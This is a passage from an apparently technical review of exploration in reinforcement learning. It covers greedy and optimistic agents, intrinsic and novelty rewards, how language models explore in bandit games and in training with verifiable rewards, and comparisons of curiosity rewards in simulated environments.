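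Another remedy is to force the agent to try the risky option a fixed number of times before it may leave. If the lead is negative after those trials, the agent leaves immediately. If the lead is L ≥ 0, it eventually leaves with probability (2/3)^(L + 1). The table averages over the possible leads.

| Remedy | Probability of abandoning the risky option for good |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 2 imaginary successes | 30% |
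| 5 imaginary successes | 9% |
| 10 imaginary successes | 1% |
| 10 forced trials | 41% |
| 100 forced trials | 3% |

Forced trials work less well than imaginary successes because they only delay the decision, while imaginary successes also protect the option from later bad luck. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that a greedy agent can permanently drop the better of two options even after trying each one a fixed number of times at the start.

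Both remedies have a drawback when the risky option is worse. If it succeeded with probability 0.4, an agent without imaginary successes would abandon it after five trials on average, and an agent with ten would abandon it after 55. Denrell and March point out the same trade-off for slower or less precise learning, which makes a learner less likely to reject good options hastily but more likely to persist with bad ones.

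The best amount of optimism depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose the risky option's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. The best number of imaginary successes is about four if the agent makes 100 choices, and about 16 if it makes 10,000. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. As optimism increases, the loss from settling on a worse option falls exponentially, while the loss from being slow to give up bad options rises. In their simulations, a greedy agent with well-chosen imaginary results matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading methods.

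An agent using any of the three rules other than greedy choice keeps returning to neglected options. Suppose the risky option fails on its first trial and the agent knows the safe option's reward.

| Rule | When the agent tries the risky option again |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Never |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | After 20 choices on average |
| UCB, C = 0.5 | After choosing the safe option nine times |
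| Thompson sampling | After four choices on average |

An epsilon-greedy agent will eventually correct the mistake, but it never stops making some choices at random. Even after learning that the risky option is better, it will choose the safe one 5% of the time. Under UCB and Thompson sampling, trials of an inferior option become rarer as evidence builds up.

### Adding an intrinsic reward

An agent can also learn values from a combined reward:

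total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

If a designer multiplies all the game points by ten, the weight β must also rise tenfold to keep the agent's choices the same.

A fading bonus makes learned values drift even when the task's rewards stay the same. Suppose a familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5 and a new one always gives 0.4. The new option also has a bonus of β ÷ √N on its Nth trial, with β set to 1, while the familiar option's bonus has already faded to almost nothing. If the agent adds the current bonus to the new option's average task reward each time it chooses, it switches to the familiar option after about 100 trials.

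If the agent instead includes each bonus in the reward it learns from, the learned value still contains the large early bonuses. With plain averages, the agent keeps choosing the worse option for about 370 trials. With a constant step size of 0.1, old bonuses lose their influence sooner, and the agent switches after about 110 trials. An observer would see a strong preference for the new option that slowly disappears, although its reward without the bonus was always 0.4.

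If the bonus weight β is too large, the agent spends too long on novelty. When the agent adds the current bonus at the moment of choice, it switches after (β ÷ 0.1)² trials, so raising β from 1 to 10 delays the switch from 100 trials to 10,000. A large β can even lead an agent to avoid reward, as in Agent57's room with the coin.

If β is too small, the agent is barely better protected from bad luck than a greedy one. Suppose the risky option from the earlier example fails on its first trial, and each option earns a bonus of β ÷ √N. The risky option's score is then β, while the safe option's is always above 0.5. If β is 0.5 or less, the agent never tries the risky option again. If β is 0.6, it does so after choosing the safe option about 36 times.

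No single weight suits every task, or every stage of one task, which is why Agent57 switches among policies with different weights. A program can also learn the intrinsic reward itself, using two nested loops:

1. The agent updates its policy to earn more total reward.
2. The program runs the updated policy and measures only the extrinsic reward.
3. It adjusts the formula for the intrinsic reward so that the next policy update should lead to more extrinsic reward.

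The learned formula might reward novelty only in certain places, or only early in an episode. But the outer loop needs extrinsic reward to evaluate a bonus. When no policy ever scores a point, which is when designers most want a bonus, the loop can't distinguish a useful bonus from a useless one.

Gershman proposes that the agent choose its own goals by expected prediction error, which here means how much better the agent expects to do than its current value estimate. If that estimate stays fixed while the agent acts, the sum of future errors equals the true value of pursuing the goal minus the estimated value. A goal whose value the agent has fully learned therefore scores zero, and the agent moves on to another. Gershman also describes a version that combines expected prediction error with ordinary value, so that an agent with nothing left to learn still prefers higher-value goals.

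### Language models as greedy agents

A language model can play a bandit game in text. The prompt lists the options and earlier results, and the model outputs its next choice. The model has no hand-written selection rule, so researchers have to infer one from its choices. They usually measure regret, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In games with ten buttons and 50 choices, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the larger two tried 65%. After about ten choices, the models had mostly stopped trying new buttons and favoured the best one they had found. Without reasoning in writing first, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

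The smallest model also had a frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever action appeared most often in the prompt, even if its rewards were low. Schmied and colleagues built artificial histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. With many repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, and the largest model chose it only 14% of the time. The largest model mostly chose greedily instead, repeating the action that had given the best rewards so far.

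Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. A model's ability to explain an exploration strategy is therefore poor evidence that it will follow one.

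Training with reinforcement learning on the game's rewards increased the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding an intrinsic reward during training, a bonus of 1 the first time the agent tried each action, raised the share from about 50% to 70% and reduced regret. The simplest remedy, making the agent try every button once at the start, was also the most effective. It brought the largest model close to UCB's performance, which suggests that the model could use the results well but didn't collect enough of them.

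### Matching UCB while giving up earlier

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained some Qwen 2.5 models on the game's rewards, some on a reward for making the same choice as UCB, and some to copy worked examples of UCB calculations. Training games lasted 50 choices, and test games lasted 300. The researchers also recorded how often an agent never chose the best option again after a certain point. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model in games with five options.

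| Agent | Average reward | Share of choices on the best option | Games with no choice of the best option from choice 50 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0% |
| Greedy choice | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Model trained on the game's rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 2% |
| Model trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 6% |
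| Model rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 8% |

The two models that learned from UCB slightly outscored it on average but gave up on the best option more often. Each agent played only 64 games, so the difference between 8% and 3% is five games versus two. Stronger evidence is that the trained models tended to choose the best option either almost always or almost never within a game, as a greedy agent does.

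The written reasoning of the model rewarded for matching UCB also points to a cause. In 98% of its explanations, it used a faulty version of the formula:

score = Q(a) + C × √(ln(N(a) + 1) ÷ N(a))

The formula omits the total number of choices, so an option's score stays the same while the agent neglects it. In the example with the risky and safe options, one early failure leaves the risky option with a score of 0.42 when C is 0.5. The safe option always scores above 0.5, so an agent following this formula never tries the risky option again, whereas true UCB returns to it after nine choices of the safe option. The model didn't follow its formula exactly, partly because it often made arithmetic mistakes. When it departed from the formula, it made the greedy choice more than 86% of the time.

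Chen and colleagues suggest that the training reward encouraged this. Late in a game, UCB itself usually picks the option with the highest average, so a model can match most of its choices without learning when to explore. Average reward over 300 choices hides much of the problem, because greedy choice alone earned 1.01.

### Results from 2026

Newer models can explore well in simple bandit games, but irrelevant wording can change how they explore. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose between options that always paid 75, 50 and 25. In some games, the options were named with random codes. In others, they were named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with the top and bottom names swapped. In the regret scores below, 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

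| Agent | Random codes | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Gemini came close to UCB in most games, but its score rose to 0.56 when it recommended clothes and the descriptions pointed to the wrong item. These figures come from only ten runs per condition. Still, each option's reward was fixed, so trying each one once would have been enough to find the best.

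Austin and colleagues also found that negative rewards made the models explore much more, even when the differences between options were the same. They suggest that the models compare rewards with a scale learned from their training text. A greedy agent that gives untried options a starting value of 0 would behave similarly, because 0 is higher than the negative values of the options it has tried.

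Poor exploration can have causes other than chasing reward. For *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which only the final answer counted. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the other three each showed red 50% of the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the button they thought favored red. People were right in about 61% of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. A perfect player would have been right in 68%.

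The researchers separated losses due to uninformative presses from losses due to misreading the results. Longer reasoning reduced losses from misreading by 10.9 percentage points on average, but losses from uninformative presses by only 3.0. Several models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model chose its presses less well than people. The presses earned no reward, so reward-seeking can't explain the poorer choices.

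Models also commit too early in larger search problems. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems where good solutions were harder to find than worse ones. In one task, the agent explored a tree whose most promising-looking branches led to mediocre rewards. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the best possible reward, while a simple program that chose branches by softmax reached 94%. With 60 queries, the scores were 77% and 97%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' results, although the researchers proved that this can't help an agent that already searches optimally. Starting over seems to help because the model is no longer influenced by its early findings.

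Instructions can help too. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found that older models such as GPT-4 had lower regret when prompted to find out which option was best rather than simply to choose it. Austin and colleagues got their models to try more options by warning them about misleading names and telling them to explore. This usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful.

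## Novelty bonuses in the training of language models

Prompts and forced trials change how a language model explores within one game, while training can change its policy more permanently. For mathematics and programming, developers now mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a sequence of actions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes only at the end.

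A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the others less probable.

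If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It also can't learn from a solution it never writes.

### Why training can narrow a model's solutions

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 60% of the time and by a rarer method 20% of the time, and makes a mistake in the remaining 20%. Both methods always give the right answer. If the model chooses among these three options by softmax, the average training update changes each option's score in proportion to:

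probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.8, so the common method's score rises by 0.12 units, the rarer method's rises by 0.04, and the score for making a mistake falls by 0.16. The common method gains more only because the model uses it more often. If the updates are small, the rarer method's share drops from 20% to 9% by the time mistakes fall to 1%.

This does no harm on a problem that both methods solve, but it can hurt on one that needs the rarer method. Researchers look for such losses by comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a larger k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

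pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows how training could raise one measure and lower the other, using invented success rates for two problems.

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0.5% | 45% | 64% |

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found that GRPO generally raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k. Results were more mixed with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, used DAPO to train a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which raised pass@1 by 2.2 percentage points and pass@64 by 0.8. On a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters, the gains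 were 1.7 and 3.6 points. Narrowing is therefore a common risk of this training, but the training doesn't always reduce what a model can solve in many attempts.

### Rewarding answers that a model finds unlikely

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, base a bonus on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The bonus is the average surprise of the answer's tokens. A model could earn an unlimited bonus of this kind by writing improbable nonsense, so they cap it:

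total reward = task reward + ω × min(|task reward| ÷ κ, α × average surprise)

The weight ω usually shrinks during training, κ sets the cap, and α scales the surprise. If a wrong answer has a task reward of −1, ω is 1 and κ is 2, the bonus can raise the total to −0.5 at most. Wrong answers get the lowest totals when the model was most confident in them, and correct answers get the highest totals when the model least expected them. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many possible next tokens, can't make this distinction because it is the same whichever token the model picks.

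Their second bonus uses a critic, a network that estimates the expected reward of a partly written answer. They train several versions of the critic's output on different samples of the data and use the standard deviation of the estimates as the bonus. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this bonus tracks a pseudo-count bonus. The two methods improved scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, by about 3 points.

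These bonuses depend on the current model, so the definition of an unusual answer shifts as training continues. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) instead measure surprise under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The model's answers ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them routine, so they average surprise over only the 100 most surprising tokens. They then calculate how many standard deviations this score lies above or below the average for correct answers to the same question, up to a limit of 2. They add a tenth of the result to the reward for a correct answer and give wrong answers no bonus.

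The researchers tested this on OLMo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate worked solutions to four kinds of logic puzzle, then trained it on the puzzles with reinforcement learning. Neither stage included mathematics problems, but they tested the model on 100 hard olympiad-style problems (OlymMATH-Hard) and on AIME 2025.

| Training on puzzles | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
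|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| The same with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

Without the bonus, reinforcement learning narrowed the model's style of reasoning even though pass@32 rose. On the olympiad problems, the average answer went from 2.0 tentative hypotheses to 0.6, and from 0.41 instances of backtracking, in which the model rejected a step and went back, to 0.08. The model instead wrote longer chains of calculation and checking. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and raised hypotheses to about 60% of their earlier level.

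The evidence that this explains the higher score is weaker. Sixteen problems were solved only with the bonus and nine only without it, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The model made 24 correct attempts at those 16 problems, and only three contained the patterns of hypothesising and backtracking that the researchers were looking for, though the patterns were rarer still in failed attempts (8 of 488). On the training puzzles, the version with the best mathematics results had 46% accuracy on *Bridges*, compared with 79.5% without the bonus, but its accuracy on *Pattern* was 13 points higher.

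### Rewarding answers that differ from one another

A bonus can also compare answers with each other. Tuyls and colleagues use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They average the last layer's hidden states over an answer and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, h. The bonus is:

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h hᵀ over the group's answers

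The matrix Σ records which directions the answers' lists already cover, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose every list has length 1 and λ is 1. If seven of eight answers point in the same direction and the eighth is at right angles to them, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2. N identical answers each get a bonus of 1/(λ + N), so the bonus works like a count but doesn't require exact repeats.

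Tuyls and colleagues first used the measure without training. The model generated a large pool of answers, and a program picked a varied subset for the checker. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four sets of mathematics and programming tasks. Selecting answers this way didn't save computation, because the model still had to write the whole pool. When the researchers added the bonus to GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model, 80 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 matched the result of 256 attempts with plain GRPO. A rival method that rewards unlikely correct answers was slightly better up to 64 attempts and worse beyond that.

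*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus only to correct answers, based on how far each one is from the most similar earlier answer. It measures this distance with a separate small model that turns text into lists of numbers. The algorithm adds the bonus after computing the advantages, so the model still learns from a group of eight correct answers, because the more unusual ones get a larger bonus. With Qwen3-1.7B, the bonus raised average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%.

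The simplest comparison is to count final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* justifies this with a bandit problem in which many options (written solutions) lead to a few outcomes (final answers), and the reward depends only on the outcome. If learning from one solution carries over to others with the same answer, a UCB-style bonus on outcomes has a regret bound that depends on the number of answers instead of the far larger number of solutions. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can easily count them. The bonus can move a model away from a wrong answer it keeps giving. But when a question has one correct answer, every correct solution has the same count, so the bonus can't favour a second correct method over the first.

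Counting whole solutions is harder. Dai and colleagues sorted them into cells by their numerical summaries and counted the visits to each cell. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them.

### A separate model for exploration

Punjwani and Goldblum found that adding a novelty bonus directly to training can hurt performance. They used random network distillation on the model's hidden states and gave the bonus only to correct answers, because training became unstable when wrong answers also received it. Compared with plain DAPO, the bonus increased the variety of Qwen3-1.7B's wording and raised the average number of different final answers on AIME 2024 from 8.5 to 9.4. But average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 45.6% to 45.1%, and pass@64 fell from 74.6% to 74.4%.

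The model also scored lower on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions than it had before any of this training. The mathematics reward can't detect such damage, since a model could lose much of its general knowledge and still solve equations. The declines were modest, and Punjwani and Goldblum only speculate that they would grow in larger training runs.

Their remedy, Exploration-Distillation, gives the bonus to a model that nobody will use afterwards:

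1. An explorer, which starts as a copy of the original model, trains with the novelty bonus.
2. A filter discards wrong answers, overlong answers and answers with repetitive loops. It keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A second copy of the original model, the student, learns to imitate these answers.
4. The student then trains by DAPO with no novelty bonus.

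The full version repeats these steps over several rounds with several explorers. It uses the same number of reinforcement-learning updates as plain DAPO, divided between explorers and student. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over the same five benchmarks, were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with four times as many updates | 47.3% | 76.2% |
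| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The method had similar advantages on the other two models tested, and the student avoided the general decline. On AIME 2024, the student scored 52.8% with both filtering and further training, but slightly less than plain DAPO's 50.1% if either was missing. The choice of novelty measure mattered less. Replacing random network distillation with a version of Tuyls and colleagues' bonus lowered the one-round average by 0.9 points, but it stayed above DAPO's.

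The direct bonus failed here, but Hu and colleagues' bonus helped the same Qwen model, and this difference is harder to explain. They measured novelty differently, used much larger training batches, and added the bonus after computing advantages. They also started from GRPO, which gets no signal from groups in which every answer is correct, whereas DAPO skips such groups. Any of these differences could matter. Their six benchmarks were all mathematical, so they could not reveal a loss of general knowledge.

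### Solving more problems without a bonus

Another approach is to train on pass@k itself. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. Under a pass@k objective, a correct answer earns credit only if the other k − 1 answers in its group are all wrong. When k is 8, this happens 70% of the time on a problem the model solves in 5% of attempts, but only 0.8% of the time on one it solves in half. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and nearly stops reinforcing the common method on easy ones, but it gives no extra credit to a rarer method that works equally well. The paper's version reduces random variation in the updates, and it improved average pass@256 by 5.2% over an earlier method of the same kind on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

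Ordinary reinforcement learning is sometimes enough to expand what an agent can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 at least once, and the model trained by GRPO solved 81, gaining five and losing one. The trained model's pass@1 was lower than the original's (33.5% against 36.3%), the reverse of the usual narrowing.

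The researchers also trained a version with a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. This agent solved 78 questions, including four that the original model had missed, but failed three that the original had solved. A hardware conflict had stopped its training at step 700 of 1,000, and the agent without the bonus also solved only 78 at step 850. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could improve without the bonus, but not that the bonus held it back. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the bonus could add little because the original model already tried about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts.

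### Curiosity while working on one problem

In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a model a novelty bonus while it trains on the problem it is trying to solve. The model writes programs that construct solutions, an evaluator scores them, and the model's weights change after each round. Each run allows up to 25,600 attempts. A low-scoring idea might lead to a good one after a few improvements, but a model trained on the score alone can abandon it early.

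CURIO adds a small world model that predicts the language model's next hidden state from the current hidden state and the chosen token. The prediction error becomes a bonus, but only when the token wasn't the language model's most probable choice. Nothing random happens after a token is chosen, so the language model can't keep earning bonuses from random outcomes, as an agent watching a television that shows random pictures can. Some errors may still never shrink, because the world model receives only one hidden state, while the language model uses all the earlier text.

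The control was the same training without the bonus. Averaged over three runs, CURIO did better than the control on five of six mathematical tasks and matched it on the sixth, packing circles into a square. The largest gain was on a matrix-design problem, where the score of a 235-billion-parameter model rose from 0.785 to 0.928. With smaller models, the gains on that problem were only about 0.02. CURIO also beat the control at removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, but in one of these tests another method without a curiosity bonus scored higher than CURIO.

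The comparison is somewhat biased in CURIO's favour because, for most tasks, Feng and colleagues chose the bonus weight after trying 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on the same tasks, while the control had no such setting to adjust. At 0.8, the bonus made results worse than the control's on some tasks.

### Varied text and varied search

Programs written by CURIO also differed more from each other than the control's did. But the measure compared only their length, number of lines and sets of characters, so it would count two versions of the same algorithm as different if one had longer comments. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't establish that the underlying ideas differed.

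Punjwani and Goldblum measured variety in wording and variety in ideas separately in answers to AIME 2024 problems. For wording, they calculated the share of four-token sequences that were distinct. For ideas, they grouped the solutions using a model trained to judge whether two solutions take the same approach, then divided the number of groups by the number of solutions. They also measured token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

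| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Token entropy | Variety of wording | Variety of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.100 |
| DAPO | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.096 |
| DAPO with four times as many updates | 0.265 | 0.302 | 0.091 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 0.306 | 0.357 | 0.120 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 0.391 | 0.339 | 0.143 |

Longer DAPO training made the model less certain about each token, but the model used fewer approaches. Over successive rounds of Exploration-Distillation, wording became less varied, while approaches became more varied and accuracy rose. When the novelty bonus had four times its usual weight, explorers gave nearly twice as many different final answers, but their student gave fewer than a model trained by plain DAPO.

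An agent can also differ from the original model without searching more widely. Zhai and colleagues trained another agent to imitate expert searches. Almost 98% of its search sequences were ones the original model had not produced for the same question. Yet it tried only about 15 different sequences per question instead of 40, and it solved 73 questions instead of 77.

A higher pass@k is better evidence because it requires correct answers, but pass@k can rise without any new approach. If training makes one method succeed 10% of the time instead of 5%, pass@16 rises from 56% to 81%. Something similar seems to have happened on the five questions that Zhai and colleagues' agent newly solved. The original model had usually found the right document with its first search but failed to use it to form the second. The trained agent began with almost the same search and made better use of the result.

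## Comparing selection rules in the same environment

The experiments on language models used different models, training algorithms, bonuses and measures of success, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in results comes from the selection rule. Ali Taïga and colleagues avoided this problem in Atari games by training one agent and changing only how it explored, and Santucci and colleagues did much the same with a simulated arm. Other researchers have changed the learner or the environment as well, to find out when the ranking of the rewards changes.

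### Fourteen rewards and a single state

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a task that involves no navigation. Each action gives the agent a reading of one number. Every number has its own predictor, which moves its estimate towards a new reading by a fraction of the error. This fraction is called the learning rate. The agent has to keep all its estimates accurate. The simplest version has four numbers. One never changes, one drifts slowly, and two give very noisy readings around a fixed average. A sensible agent samples all four at first and then concentrates on the drifting number, because it is the only one that still needs tracking.

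Linke and colleagues tried more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings and ran each 200 times. One of the simplest rewards, Weight Change, is the size of the latest change in an estimate, which equals the learning rate times the size of the error. With a fixed learning rate, this reward never fades for a noisy number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each reading moves the estimate by about 0.08 on average. Agents with fixed learning rates kept returning to the noisy numbers.

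The researchers then let each predictor adjust its own learning rate, lowering it when the errors kept changing sign and raising it when they kept the same sign. The rate for the noisy numbers fell, and the reward fell with it. Weight Change now led the agent to the drifting number and gave the lowest average error of any reward (0.108), although another reward reached 0.109. Squared prediction error did worst, at 0.292. A reward based on the change in average error between two periods led the agent to sample all four numbers about equally, whatever the length of the periods. In a harder version with eight numbers, Weight Change beat every other reward and uniform sampling.

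Linke and colleagues concluded that designers should build better predictors and keep the reward simple. They did not test count-based or empowerment rewards because their task had only one state, so both would have led the agent to sample every action equally often.

### Six rewards in worlds of 100 states

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, tested six rewards in environments with 100 states. Their agents start without knowing how the states connect. They count what follows each action and turn the counts into probabilities. If an agent has taken an action n times in some state, and k of those times led to a particular next state, then:

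estimated probability = (k + 1/100) ÷ (n + 1)

The agent treats an untried action as equally likely to lead to any of the 100 states. After one try, the estimated probability of the state it led to rises from 0.01 to 0.505. The agent uses these estimates to calculate how much future intrinsic reward each action should bring, then chooses by softmax. The agents all had perfect memory and planned in the same way. The researchers tuned the softmax temperature separately for each combination of reward, environment and measure of success, so that no reward performed worse because of a poor setting.

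Four of the rewards were novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) combines surprise with a reward for varying the agent's actions. Successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration (SPIE) rewards the agent for reaching a state that is easy to reach from its current state but hard to reach from elsewhere, such as the far side of a narrow passage.

A program generated the environments by linking rooms with corridors and giving some rooms special properties. A sink room has many one-way connections leading into it, so it is easy to enter, like the starting point of a game that returns the player there after every death. A source room has one-way connections leading out to distant places, like an airport. In a random room, each action takes the agent to a random neighbouring state.

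Gruaz and colleagues ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 environments of each class and measured three things:

- Discovery is the share of states that the agent has visited.
- Model accuracy is how close the agent's estimated probabilities are to the true ones.
- Even coverage is how close the agent comes to visiting all states equally often.

Visiting states evenly matters when something valuable might appear later. An agent that spends a share p of its steps in a state returns there every 1/p steps on average. If it visits 100 states equally often, it returns to each one every 100 steps on average. If half the states get 1.5% of the visits each and the other half get 0.5% each, the average return time across states rises to 133 steps.

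### How the environment changed the ranking

Novelty seekers had the most even coverage in every class. The other results depended more on the environment:

| Environment | Main result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rooms only | Novelty, surprise and information gain were about equally good at discovery | Nothing traps or distracts the agent |
| One sink room | Novelty was best at discovery | Agents that try every action keep falling into the sink |
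| One source room | Surprise and information gain gave more accurate models than novelty | The agent has to return to the room many times to try all its exits |
| One random room | Surprise and MOP gave poor coverage | The random room keeps producing surprises |
| One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain had an advantage in model accuracy | There are many actions to try |

The formulas explain much of this. The first time an agent tries an action, the information gain is 0.65 nats. If the second try leads to the same state, the gain is only 0.06 nats. Surprise falls more slowly, from 4.6 nats to 0.68, but it also approaches zero if the action always has the same result. In a random room with four equally likely neighbours, surprise never falls much below 1.4 nats, which is an example of the noisy-TV problem.

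Empowerment seekers explored badly in every class, as might be expected from the formula. In a state where the agent has tried nothing, its model predicts the same spread of outcomes for every action, so the estimated empowerment is zero. The agents mostly stayed where they had already been. Gruaz and colleagues point out that empowerment was meant for a different purpose. Earlier work mostly assumed that the agent already knew how its environment worked, and used the measure to find places where the agent had a lot of control.

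Changing the layout affected novelty even more. In one test, 96 states formed either a single line or a branching tree, and a small sink room held the other four. Novelty and SPIE were among the best rewards in the line and among the worst in the tree, both for discovery and for model accuracy. A novelty seeker that knows a way to a rarely visited state may go there instead of trying an unknown action, because the unknown action's expected novelty is only an average over all 100 states. This does little harm in a line, but in a tree the agent can miss whole branches. Adding more connections to the sink favoured novelty and SPIE.

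This result is a reason not to draw general conclusions from one maze. A 2021 experiment by Xu and colleagues found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration, but Gruaz and colleagues note that it used an environment much like the line. They suggest repeating the experiment with a tree environment.

### Mixing novelty and information gain

To see how far the rankings held, the researchers varied the amount of branching and the number and size of the rooms, which gave 135 further classes. On average, information gain came first for discovery and model accuracy, and novelty came first for even coverage. They then combined the two:

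reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5, the agent performed nearly as well as it did with the best single reward on all three measures in every class. With α at 0.75, it sometimes discovered states faster than an agent that sought only information gain. Any amount of novelty brought coverage close to the best.

The same pattern appeared when there was an extrinsic reward to find. Information gain did best when the reward was present from the start. It also did best when the reward appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location, because the main advantage then was an accurate model. Novelty did best when the reward appeared late and unannounced, because a novelty seeker was still visiting every part of the environment. A mix with α at 0.75 was close to the best in all three tests.

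These agents had far better memory and planning than most practical systems, and Gruaz and colleagues leave open how the results would change with weaker agents. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) offers some support, finding that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty both in small tabular agents and in agents based on DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks.

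### Where the agents spent their time

Gruaz and colleagues also followed the agents for 10,000 steps in environments with one room of each kind. Agents that chose at random spent most of their time in the sink, because random actions seldom lead out of it. Novelty seekers soon divided their time almost evenly. SPIE seekers did the same more slowly. Surprise seekers moved into the random room once they had learned enough about the rest, and MOP seekers behaved similarly.

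Information-gain seekers explored widely, then gradually began to act at random because, with little left to learn, every action brought almost no reward. Someone who saw only this later behavior might conclude that the agent had never been curious. Empowerment seekers usually stayed in the sink while learning, but spent most of their time in the source room when the researchers gave them a correct model of the whole environment. The reward was the same in both cases, so their apparent preference between rooms depended on what they knew.

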